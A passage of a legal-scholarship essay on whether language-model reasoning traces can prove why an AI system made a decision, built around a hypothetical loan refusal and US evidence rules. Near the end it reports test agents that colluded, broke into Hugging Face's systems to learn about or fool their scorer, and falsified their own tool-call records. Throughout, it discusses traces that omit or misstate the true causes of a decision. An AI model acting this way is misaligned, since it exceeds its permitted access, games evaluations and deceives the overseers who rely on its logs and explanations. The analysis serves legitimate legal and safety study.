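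The judge in the humanities grants case left open whether a model's reasoning could serve as the explanation the law requires if an agency let the model decide. Ping's *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* considers that question for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out its steps.

Ping requires that the decision fit the evidence and use it accurately, that the explanation be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the result, and that the explanation match the process the model followed. Ping finds that chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy in early studies but is not yet good enough. The prompting can make a model more prone to confirmation bias, and the model may reason well but then depart from that reasoning in its final answer. It can also make invented facts harder to detect, because the written steps raise the model's measured confidence.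 Officials who trust automated systems too readily might then approve the result.

Reproducing a result is a weak check on the reasons given for it. If the postcode caused a refusal, running the same model again may produce the same refusal and the same paragraph about trading history. The third requirement matters most, and it is stricter than *Chenery*, the case from which Ping derives it. *Chenery* stops an agency from inventing a reason afterwards, but it doesn't usually make the agency prove that the reason it gave at the time produced the decision. A court could therefore accept a trace as an agency's official reasons while knowing very little about what caused the model's decision.

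#### Pretext in discrimination cases

*Chenery* does not bind private employers and lenders, but in a discrimination case the other side can try to prove that their stated reason is a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one. Federal courts often use a sequence from the employment case *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The worker first presents basic facts that suggest discrimination. The employer must then produce evidence of a lawful reason, but the court does not yet decide whether to believe it. Finally, the worker can try to prove that the reason is false.

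In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2000) described how one worker did this. The company dismissed Reeves, a supervisor, and filled his job with people in their thirties. It said he had kept inaccurate attendance records, mostly by marking workers as present at 7 a.m. when they must have been late. Reeves testified that the time clock often failed to read employees' cards, so supervisors checked who was there and wrote in the time by hand. Under cross-examination, Chesnut, a manager who had recommended the dismissal, conceded that the clock sometimes malfunctioned and that supervisors wrote in seven o'clock. Chesnut had also blamed Reeves for an error on two days when Reeves was in hospital.

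The jury found for Reeves, and an appeals court overturned the verdict because it wanted more evidence that age was the motive. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that jurors who find an employer's reason false may infer that the employer was covering up discrimination, though they don't have to.

On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court again declined to reconsider this framework, according to National Law Review's *Debate Over McDonnell Douglas Burden-Shifting Framework Continues* (2026), although Thomas and Justice Neil Gorsuch have both criticised it. In August the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, kept using the framework because its own precedents required it to. Another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, has made the employer's stated reason less decisive. LexBlog's *McDonnell Douglas and the Convincing Mosaic* (2025) reports that the court ruled in *Ismael v. Roundtree* that a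 worker's failure to disprove the reason can't by itself end the case before trial. Other evidence may still add up to a "convincing mosaic" of discrimination.

If a court used the same sequence for the loan, the trace could help the lender produce a lawful reason, but the applicant could still challenge it. But a false trace might hurt the lender less than a false statement by a manager. The inference in *Reeves* depends partly on dishonesty, and the lender may have believed what the model wrote. It also depends on the employer being in the best position to know its actual reason, which may not be true of a lender that rents its model. If courts treated traces exactly like people's explanations, the lender could rely on a convincing trace and plead ignorance if it proved wrong.

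### A witness and a model

The third premise is the weakest. The lack of an oath counts against a trace less than it might seem, because an oath deters lying but does not prevent honest mistakes. A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something important commits a crime, and no such threat works on software. But the people who explained their choice of stockings were not lying, and an honest loan officer could swear to the wrong reason without committing perjury.

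Cross-examination is more useful, because a lawyer can confront a witness with facts that don't fit their account, as happened to Chesnut. A lawyer can question a model too, but the reply would be new text from a new run, not a memory of the refusal. The lender's staff can testify about why they chose the model and what they put in the prompt, but nobody in the courtroom can answer for the paragraph on trading history as Chesnut had to answer for his account of the attendance records.

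The trace's biggest advantage over a person's explanation is that a tester can re-run the model with a different postcode to see whether the decision changes, whereas a loan officer can't reconsider an application without remembering the first review.

However, only a tested trace has this advantage, and under the parity argument courts would accept an untested one. Courts rely on people's accounts of their reasons partly because they have little other evidence. In *Reeves*, the Supreme Court repeated an earlier remark that there will seldom be "eyewitness" testimony about an employer's mental processes. A lender that can still run the model that refused the loan has less excuse for offering an untested trace, because it can use the model to test it.

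Jurors are also less able to judge a trace than a person's explanation. They have spent their lives noticing how other people mistake or disguise their motives, but that experience helps little with a neural network. Because models learn to write from human text, a trace sounds like a person's reasoning, and jurors may assume without evidence that the same things influence a model's decisions and a person's.

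A model also decides far more cases than any one official. A bank's loan officers have different prejudices, and some may have none, but a biased model can repeat the same bias across thousands of applications. This makes the bias more harmful, though it also provides more decisions to check for it.

### When a good justification is enough

Slosser and Olsen would reject much of this comparison, because they think legal explanations exist to justify decisions, not to describe what happened in a person's head or a neural network. They are responding to Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who argued in 2023 that administrative law looks for the reasons that actually motivated an official. On that view, people can be asked for such reasons, but an AI system has no motives to report. Slosser and Olsen reply that an official's motives may have nothing to do with what justifies the decision. They think the institution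 only has to be able to give good legal reasons for it, and that a model is good enough if it writes those reasons as well as an official does.

This reply works where the law determines the answer. Suppose a statute grants a pension to anyone with thirty years of contributions, and an agency's model refuses a claimant because it counts only twenty-six. If the trace gives the rule and the count, she knows what to contest and can look for evidence of the missing years. If the count is right, she is not entitled to the pension, however the model reached its decision.

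The reply is less convincing where the law leaves a choice, as in the case of the repair business, because a model can then justify either decision. Slosser and Olsen suggest evaluating explanations with something like a Turing test, which checks whether a judge can tell a machine's text from a person's. A trace that gave good reasons but left out the postcode could easily pass.

The census case is awkward for Slosser and Olsen too, since it comes from administrative law, their own subject. The Supreme Court held that the Secretary's choice was not arbitrary on the evidence before him, but it still rejected his explanation after comparing it with how the decision came about. Slosser and Olsen could answer that the Court examined how a department behaved rather than one man's private thoughts, which fits their emphasis on institutions, but the Court still required more than a good justification.

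A claim of intentional discrimination is a claim about cause. *Reeves* required proof that age "actually played a role" in the dismissal and had a determinative influence on the outcome. The owner of the repair business complains that her postcode decided the matter. The paragraph about fourteen months of trading might be a complete answer if she complained only that the lender had ignored its own criteria.

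## What a trace may be admitted to prove

The evidentiary value of the paragraph about fourteen months of trading depends on what a lawyer offers it to prove. The lawyers in the loan case might offer it for six purposes. Only some of these require the trace to be right about why the model refused, so an unfaithful trace serves the others as well as a faithful one.

### Purposes that need little faithfulness

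A trace can prove simply that the model wrote certain words. Suppose the lender forwards the chain of thought to a loan broker, and the text wrongly says the owner of the repair business was once bankrupt. If she sues for defamation, she can use the text to prove what the broker read, even if nothing in it affected the refusal. The Air Canada tribunal likewise didn't need to determine why the chatbot made a false statement about fares.

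A trace can also prove what information the model had. The lender might claim that its software removes addresses before the form reaches the model. If the trace names the applicant's street, that claim is almost certainly false, whether or not the street affected the decision. The inference is weaker for details that a model could guess, such as a clean credit record. The prompt and the action log are better evidence for those. A trace that omits the address does not prove that the model lacked it, because a model can have an address in its input and never write it down.

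A trace may also be admitted to prove notice, meaning that someone knew or should have known of a risk. Suppose the lender's compliance staff had read samples of traces for six months, and dozens included the words "this district is a poor risk". The applicant could offer those traces to prove that the lender had a warning and ignored it. Punitive damages under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act depend partly on how persistent and how intentional the lender's violations were, so the warning could affect how much she receives. She would have to prove who read the traces and when, but not that the traces were faithful, because even a mistaken warning can give notice.

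A lawyer might also use a trace to contradict a later explanation. Suppose the chain of thought had given the firm's district as the reason for refusal, while the letter cited the firm's short trading history. If the manager testifies that location never came up, the applicant's lawyer can show him the trace. It contradicts him as a colleague's e-mail would, because it isn't his own earlier statement. Jurors could then disbelieve the letter, and under *Reeves* a false reason can support an inference of discrimination. But the contradiction doesn't establish which account is right, and both could be wrong.

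### When the trace has to be right about the cause

The lender wants to use the reasoning trace to prove that the short trading history caused the refusal and that the postcode didn't. To prove the first point, the trace only has to be accurate about the factor it names. To prove the second, it also has to be complete, because the lender is relying on the fact that the trace doesn't mention the postcode.

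The applicant would be in a better position if the trace included "this district is a poor risk", since she would need it to be accurate but not complete. She would still need evidence that the sentence affected the decision, because even a damning sentence may have almost no effect, as in the blackmail experiment. Either side would therefore do better to offer the trace with re-runs of the application that an expert can explain.

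### Whose intention the text can prove

Courts attribute intention to people, or to companies acting through people, and a conversation with a chatbot can help to prove it. *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, is an example. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds and promised the sellers up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. When a new game seemed likely to trigger the payment, Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, asked ChatGPT how to avoid it. Krafton later removed the studio's leaders. In March 2026, Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled that the company had breached the contract, and Kim's exchanges with ChatGPT were part of the evidence of his intent.

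Kim's questions to ChatGPT were evidence of his aims because he wrote them, and its answers mattered because he read them and could act on them. Neither use required knowing what had caused ChatGPT to generate its advice, so it was irrelevant whether the answers faithfully reflected the process that produced them.

In the loan case, the equivalent is the system prompt, which the lender's employees wrote. The chain of thought is not evidence of what the lender wanted, because nobody at the lender wrote it. Even a sentence such as "we should keep people like this out" would reveal little about the lender's intentions unless an employee read it and left the system running, or adopted it, as Justin Fox adopted ChatGPT's rationale for the Colfax grant.

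### Relevance and the risk of misleading jurors

Rule 401's low threshold for relevance excludes very few traces. Even if the lender's traces include only a quarter of the factors that influence its model, the postcode's absence from this one makes it slightly less likely that the postcode was a cause, which is enough to make the trace relevant. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee that drafts changes to those rules, recommends publishing for comment a change to Rule 104 that would require the party offering evidence to show that a fact-finder could reasonably find it relevant. The trace would probably still meet that standard.

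Rule 403 is a more serious obstacle, because the applicant could argue that jurors will treat several fluent paragraphs as the testimony of whoever made the decision. No widely known experiment has tested how mock jurors weigh a model's chain of thought as an account of a disputed decision, but researchers have studied how other readers respond to explanations from AI systems. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident that a model's answers were correct, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether right or wrong, on tasks that included questions from the law school admission test.

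These findings support the applicant only indirectly. The participants had no opposing lawyer to point out weaknesses and no fellow jurors to argue with. They were also judging whether an answer was correct, whereas jurors in the loan case would judge whether an explanation gave the real cause.

Rule 403 favours admission, so the judge might admit the trace to prove what information the model had and tell jurors not to use it as proof of why the model refused. Jurors may find that instruction hard to follow once they have read the trace. If the lender has no evidence of how often its model's traces omit factors that affect decisions, a judge could reasonably exclude the trace as proof that the postcode played no part.

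### Hearsay needs a person

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as a *person's* assertion, and a language model isn't a person.

The Ninth Circuit applied this distinction to software in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Prosecutors had used a Google Earth image with a marker at the place where border agents said they had arrested the defendant. The court held that a marker the program placed automatically from coordinates was not hearsay, though one that a person had placed and labelled by hand would have been. A chain of thought seems to belong in the same category as the automatic marker. Furman also expects the hearsay rule not to apply to AI output, but for the practical reason that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination,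 and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

A person's statement is still hearsay when a model repeats it. If the trace quotes a credit agency employee's note that the owner hides her debts, the lender can't use the trace to prove that she hides them unless the note falls within a hearsay exception.

The refusal letter and the system prompt are the lender's own statements, so the rules allow the applicant to offer them against the lender. The lender can't rely on the same rule to offer its letter in its own favour.

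Rule 803(6) provides a hearsay exception for records that a business makes as a regular practice, at or near the time of the events recorded, from information supplied by someone with knowledge. The exception doesn't apply if the opponent shows that the records are untrustworthy. The lender would need it only if a court decided that the chain of thought was hearsay. Routine storage would then satisfy part of the rule, but the lender would struggle to identify the "someone with knowledge" of why the model refused.

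### Treating a machine as a source to be tested

Under the definition of hearsay, a lender would need an exception to offer a loan officer's memo as proof of her reasons for refusing a loan, but would not need one to offer the same paragraph written by a model as proof of the model's reasons.

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that some machine output depends on the credibility of its source, just as human testimony does. A machine can analyse its data badly, express its results unclearly, or be designed to give false output. Roth calls these "black box dangers", and they matter when a party offers the output to prove that what it claims is true. On that reasoning, the chain of thought needs a credibility test if the lender uses it to prove the cause of the refusal, but not if the applicant uses it only to prove what a broker read.

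Roth doesn't think the hearsay rule is the right test, because an oath and a courtroom appearance do nothing to expose a machine's errors. She proposes safeguards suited to machines, including rules for their design and operation, pretrial disclosure, access for the other side to test them, ways to impeach their output, and jury instructions. She also argues that in criminal cases a machine can be a "witness" that the defendant has a constitutional right to confront through meaningful impeachment.

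One objection is that disclosure may achieve little with a neural network. The source code of an older forensic program can reveal a mistaken rule, but a language model's weights contain no readable rules about postcodes. Access for testing would be much more useful to the applicant, though a lender that rents its model may be unable to grant it. Companies also resist these safeguards because they cost money and put trade secrets at risk. Another objection is that courts already have a reliability test for experts and don't need a theory of machine credibility. Furman's committee takes roughly that view, comparing the problems of AI output to those of expert testimony.

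Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University prefers to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of his forthcoming article. Bellin thinks the existing rules handle experts who use AI and forgeries made with it, but no rule directly stops an ordinary witness, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Under the extended rule, the officer could not repeat ChatGPT's answer unless a hearsay exception applied. Bellin argues that the exceptions would let in the AI evidence that deserves to be admitted.

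Furman's point about cross-examination is an obvious objection, because calling the model to court would not solve the problem the way calling a person might. Bellin could reply that many hearsay exceptions already admit statements without cross-examination, but those exceptions rest on assumptions about people. Rule 803(3), for example, admits a person's statement of a present motive, partly because people are supposed to know their own motives. A court that applied this exception literally to a chain of thought would admit the text as evidence of the model's motive, which is the use that requires the most faithfulness. The rule on opposing parties' statements might work better. If the model counted as the lender's agent, the applicant could use that rule to offer the text against the lender, but the lender could not use it to offer the text in its own favor.

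### Proving that the record is genuine

Authentication requires enough evidence for a reasonable fact-finder to conclude that an item is what the party offering it claims it is. This threshold is low, but whether an item meets it depends on the claim. A lender that received only a provider's summary can authenticate it as a summary, but not as the model's raw chain of thought.

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item with evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". For a trace, that process could be the lender's software storing the model's text or the model describing the causes of its answers. An engineer could show that the file is genuine by testifying that the software stores the text unchanged. She would need different evidence to show that the model describes those causes accurately, but a party does not need that evidence to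 authenticate the trace as text the model wrote.

Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, argues that Rule 901(b)(9) doesn't belong among the authentication rules because it concerns a system's validity, and he wants it repealed. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found only nineteen federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule. In only two of them had the party offering the evidence used the rule. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, had worried that repeal would affect simple machines such as electric scales, but almost all the cases concerned phones, computers and similar devices. Courts sometimes confused authentication with validity. In a Mississippi case, a judge held that data from a UPS truck was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address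 the system's accuracy.

An employee can easily edit a stored trace. Furman's committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for evidence fabricated with generative AI, but the rule would not cover a paragraph someone typed by hand. The applicant would need ordinary evidence of tampering, such as a provider's copy with different wording.

### Experts and their methods

Under Rule 702, the party that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the fact-finder, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check this themselves. They can consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it.

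An expert who testified that the postcode played no part because the chain of thought doesn't mention it would do badly on most of these points. Researchers have tested this method, and the rate at which models mention what influenced them varies so widely that the expert would need results for the lender's own model and for factors like the postcode.

Judges have already excluded experts who relied on tools they could not explain. In papers for its May 2026 meeting, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reproduced an article about two such cases. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, the federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert's testimony. He had used one tool to score the importance of patents but could not explain how it calculated the scores. He understood how a second tool worked, but gave its inputs equal weight without justifying that choice. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York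 case about a trust, an expert had checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember what he had typed. When the court entered the same prompt into Copilot repeatedly, it got a different value each time.

An expert can more safely use the chain of thought as a source of hypotheses. If trading history, turnover and debts appear in it, the expert can vary those factors, re-run the application, and base an opinion on the results.

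The lender could try to avoid Rule 702 by calling no expert. Its manager, as an ordinary witness, can't give an opinion that requires specialised knowledge, such as what happened inside the network. But he could identify the file, read the text aloud and leave the lawyer to argue that the text gives the reason for the decision. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party that offers AI output today usually has to satisfy only the rules on relevance, prejudice and authentication, without a real hearing on reliability.

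### Proposed Rule 707

Furman's committee drafted Rule 707 to close that gap. The committee has considered AI evidence since 2023. In May 2025 it voted 8–1 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The draft came out on 15 August 2025 and was open for comment until 16 February 2026. It would apply Rule 702's four requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same evidence would fall under Rule 702 coming from a witness. It would exempt simple scientific instruments.

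The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony, as ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) shared the rule's goals but argued that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The Department of Justice thought Rule 702 already covered the problem. Others objected to the cost of experts, and most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026:

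| | August 2025 draft | May 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Machine-generated evidence | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Reliability test | Refers to Rule 702's four requirements | Writes out the same four |
| Need for an expert | Not specified | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Warning to the other side | Not specified | Reasonable notice |
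| What it exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts so well established that a court may accept them without proof |

The lender could argue that neither version reaches its model's chain of thought. Both versions cover only evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it, and Rule 702 would not apply to a loan officer who testifies about why she refused a loan, because she is an ordinary witness. But that comparison assumes that a model's account of its reasons draws on self-knowledge, as a person's does. The better comparison is a witness who testifies about what caused a neural network's output. That witness would have to be an expert, because nobody could know the cause from everyday experience.

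The draft note accompanying the revision would make the lender's task difficult, because a judge should usually find that the party offering a system's output has not shown it to be reliable if nobody can explain how the system reached it. An expert can overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and producing validation studies with a low error rate. For the chain of thought, those studies would have to show that the model rarely misstates or omits the factors behind its answers. Evidence that most of the lender's borrowers repay would validate its lending decisions but not the model's explanations of them. Under the note, judges should also consider which records the system keeps or deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent has access for testing. The note also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because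 a machine produced it.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to consult technology experts before seeking a second round of comments. Proskauer reports that the Standing Committee, the body above it, sent the rule back for further study in June. At panels in Boston on 15 October, speakers struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley (2026) reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI rules project. Even if officials revive it, the rule could not take effect before December 2029, according to the *Texas Law Review* essay.

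### Ontario and England

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has gone further towards adopting special rules. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes four proposals put out for consultation in 2025, and was written by a member of the subcommittee that drafted them. The proposals define AI, set requirements for parties that offer AI-generated evidence, create a way to challenge its authenticity, and regulate AI output in expert reports. The framework requires disclosure of the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. A lender that rents its model could supply the prompts but might know very little about how the model was trained.

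Under Ontario's proposals, if a party challenged the authenticity of AI-generated evidence, the party offering it would have to prove on the balance of probabilities that its probative value exceeded its prejudicial effect. This test is stricter than Rule 403, which admits evidence unless its dangers substantially outweigh its probative value. The Toronto Lawyers' Association objected that Ontario's existing law could already deal with AI evidence. In November 2026 the proposals were with the province's Attorney General, and the subcommittee member expected a final text soon.

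English law took the opposite approach to computer evidence. A 1984 statute had required prosecutors to prove that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, which left a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

The Post Office cases showed how hard it could be to produce that evidence. From 1999, branch managers faced prosecution because the Horizon accounting system showed money missing from their branches. Many said the figures were wrong, but the Post Office and the supplier, Fujitsu, held the technical records. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. The Ministry of Justice asked for views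 on the presumption in January 2025.

The loan applicant would face a similar imbalance, because the lender and the provider hold the records she would need to challenge the chain of thought. But a presumption that the model was working correctly would prove less than a similar presumption about Horizon. An accounting system is supposed to give the true balance, so a false shortfall is a malfunction. A language model can omit the postcode from its reasoning even when all its software works as designed.

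## How to test a trace in a single case

In a re-run test, an expert runs the model many times on the original application and many times on a version with one factor changed, then compares how often it refuses. If the firm's fourteen months of trading caused the refusal, as the chain of thought suggests, the model should refuse far less often when the application shows a longer trading history.

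### Running the test

1. Fix the model and everything it receives. The expert uses the dated version that refused the loan, with the same settings, system prompt and form. The model requested a credit record during the original run, so the test software returns the copy stored in the action log. A fresh record might be different.
2. Write down the plan. Before the first run, the expert records which factors to change, what to change them to, and how many runs to do. An expert who tried forty postcodes and reported only the one with the largest effect would mislead the court.
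3. Repeat the original application, starting a new conversation each time, and record the share of refusals.
4. Change one factor and do the same. The expert alternates between versions of the form, so that a change on the provider's servers halfway through affects them all.
5. Compare the refusal rates and calculate the margin of error.
6. Repeat the comparison with the chain of thought held fixed. Up to this point the model has written a new one in every run. Now the expert attaches chains of thought from the original form to the changed form and has the model generate only the answer.

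Anyone who can send requests to the model can do every step except the last, which requires the raw chain of thought and software that accepts other text in its place. A lender that rents its model from a provider that withholds raw reasoning would have to skip that step. It could still apply the but-for test, which needs only the total effect.

### Eight hundred runs of one application

In this invented example, the expert runs each version of the repair firm's form through the model 200 times. One version says the firm has been trading for ten years, and another uses a postcode from a wealthy district.

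| Form | Refusals in 200 runs | Refusal rate | Fall in the rate (95% interval) | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 184 | 92% | | |
| Ten years' trading | 176 | 88% | 4 points (−2 to 10) | 4–13% |
| Other postcode | 58 | 29% | 63 points (56 to 70) | 68–77% |

The margin of error for the difference between two rates p and q, with n runs of each, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n). For the postcode, the margin is about 7 percentage points either way.

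The interval for trading history includes zero, so the longer history may have made no difference. The expert would need nearly 900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of four points. Even if those runs detected it, an effect that small would not support the lender's explanation, because it could not make the trading history a probable cause of the refusal.

The last column gives the bounds on the probability of necessity, the chance that this refusal would not have happened without the factor. For the postcode, the lower bound is (0.92 − 0.29)/0.92, or 68%, and the upper bound is (1 − 0.29)/0.92, or 77%. These figures leave out sampling error in the measured rates, which could put the lower bound for the postcode at about 61% and the upper bound for the trading history at about 19%.

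On this evidence, a jury could find that the postcode was more likely than not a cause of the refusal, but could not find the same about the trading history. The trace includes the trading history, which probably made no difference, and omits the postcode, which probably did. To win a claim of racial discrimination, the applicant would still have to connect the postcode with her ethnicity.

Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause when either of two factors is enough for a refusal. That is unlikely here, because if fourteen months of trading had been enough, the model would have kept refusing the firm in the wealthy district, but it refused in only 29% of those runs. The trading history might still explain some of those 58 refusals, which the expert could check by changing both factors together.

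For the final comparison, the expert takes the 200 chains of thought that the model wrote for the original form and attaches each to a form with the other postcode. Suppose the model now refuses 170 times, or 85%. The direct effect of the postcode is then 92 − 85 = 7 points. The other 56 points of its total effect come from what the postcode led the model to write.

The lender's expert might show the jury only this comparison and conclude that the reasoning determined the decision. That would mislead the jury, because the comparison holds fixed the text through which the postcode had most of its effect. The applicant's expert could respond by counting how often the model calls fourteen months "short" with each postcode on the form.

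### Objections to the test

#### The model has gone

By the time of the trial, the provider may have retired the model or changed it without changing its name. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists this among the ways evidence about AI systems disappears. A lender that uses an open-weight model can avoid the problem by keeping a copy. Otherwise, a judge might order the provider to make the old version available, if it still has the weights.

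A successor model is a poor substitute unless it behaves like the original. The expert can check this by running the successor on several hundred of the lender's stored applications and comparing the results with the recorded decisions. The sample should include young and old firms from both kinds of district, because a successor could match the original's overall refusal rate and still treat postcodes differently than the original did.

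#### The output varies

The test measures refusal rates, which can be stable even when nobody can predict a single run. This is the reply if the lender argues that re-runs are meaningless because, as Cen and colleagues note, the same input can produce different outcomes.

A refusal rate that changes from day to day is a bigger problem. If the model refuses the original form 184 times in 200 on Monday but only 130 times in 200 on Friday, something has changed, and the expert can't assume that either rate applied on the day of the refusal. The expert should run the original form on several days. The expert shouldn't set the temperature to zero to get more consistent results unless the lender did, because that would test a different system from the one the lender used.

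#### The changed form is unrealistic

A firm that claims ten years of trading but has a credit record that begins last year looks suspicious. The model might refuse the loan because it suspects fraud, and that could hide a real benefit from the longer trading history. This might explain why 176 of the 200 runs still ended in refusal, and the lender's lawyer would be right to raise this possibility.

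The expert can change the credit record to match and search the chains of thought for remarks about inconsistencies. As a control, the expert could also swap the postcode for one from a very similar district, which shouldn't matter much. If that swap also cuts refusals by 60 points, the model is probably reacting to something other than the wealth of the district.

#### The factors come in bundles

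Changing the postcode alone may understate the effect of location, because the model could still infer the original district from the street and city on the form. The expert should run one version that changes only the postcode and another that changes every sign of location to match.

A postcode also carries information about income, ethnicity and how often local firms default on loans. A re-run can show that the model responds to the postcode, but not which of these it inferred. Comparing districts with similar incomes and default rates but different ethnic make-up would help separate the effect of ethnicity from the other two and give the applicant some of the evidence she needs. Real districts rarely match on everything else, so the separation will be imperfect.

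#### The agent worked for days

The lender's agent made one tool call, and the test software can return the same result in every re-run. An agent that works for days is much harder to test, since each action affects what it sees next. If a re-run departs from the original at the second step, the agent may request a web page that nobody stored or write to another agent that no longer exists.

An expert can instead restart the agent from a saved point shortly before the disputed decision, change one factor, and let it continue many times. This tests only the last part of the run. If the factor had already influenced the agent's earlier notes, the saved text would still contain them, and the test would underestimate the factor's effect.

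### An inquiry into motive without re-runs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to establish, among other things, why the agents did it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

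The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to attack a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They might have been looking for answers to their tasks, or for information about the test's automatic scorer so they could fool it.

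#### The records

METR had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' actions and raw chains of thought. Few litigants could expect this much evidence, but even these transcripts gave no times for individual actions, and most lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR suspected that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and found that they covered roughly 30%. OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. The loan applicant's lawyer should likewise ask how the lender chose any sample of traces it hands over.

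#### Checking words against actions

To test how complete the transcripts were, METR drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search for the action that sent each one. The agents found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for nearly all the others. After matching a message to a transcript, an investigator can compare what the agent told other agents with what it had written in its chain of thought just before. METR also estimated when each action happened and checked a sample of 20 estimates against exact times from OpenAI. The estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

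Agents had falsified records of their own tool calls in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%). One transcript contains a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind but couldn't rule out subtler ones. An action log is independent of the model only if the model can't alter it, so a party that relies on a log should be ready to prove the model couldn't have altered it.

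METR found no evidence that the agents manipulated their chains of thought to fool the scorer. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer would look only at their actions, though METR doesn't know why. This makes the chains of thought somewhat better evidence than text written for an audience, but they could still omit factors that influenced the agents.

#### How firmly METR answered

METR had an AI model tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several:

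| Apparent reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model judged the scorer to be the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. The 60% is a share of agents, not the probability that any particular agent had that motive.

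OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the tagging and most of METR's other reading. About 5% of the attackers were copies of the same model. METR warns that its analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. It could not rule out that these agents had lied.

METR calls its answers preliminary and writes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Some of the agents' behaviour fits this explanation. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating sent others to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the test's target programs. When they found none, the coordinating agent seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

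A re-run could have tested the motive more directly. The agents had worked out how to generate the hidden codes, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheaters, a check OpenAI had not set up. An experimenter could tell new agents that nobody would read their transcripts and see whether they still attacked. If they did, the wish to understand the scorer would look much less like a but-for cause.

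METR could not run that experiment on the internal model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Even with the model, nobody could have replayed several days of messages among hundreds of agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for inquiries into whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour, and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, one reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

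### Who loses when nobody can run the test

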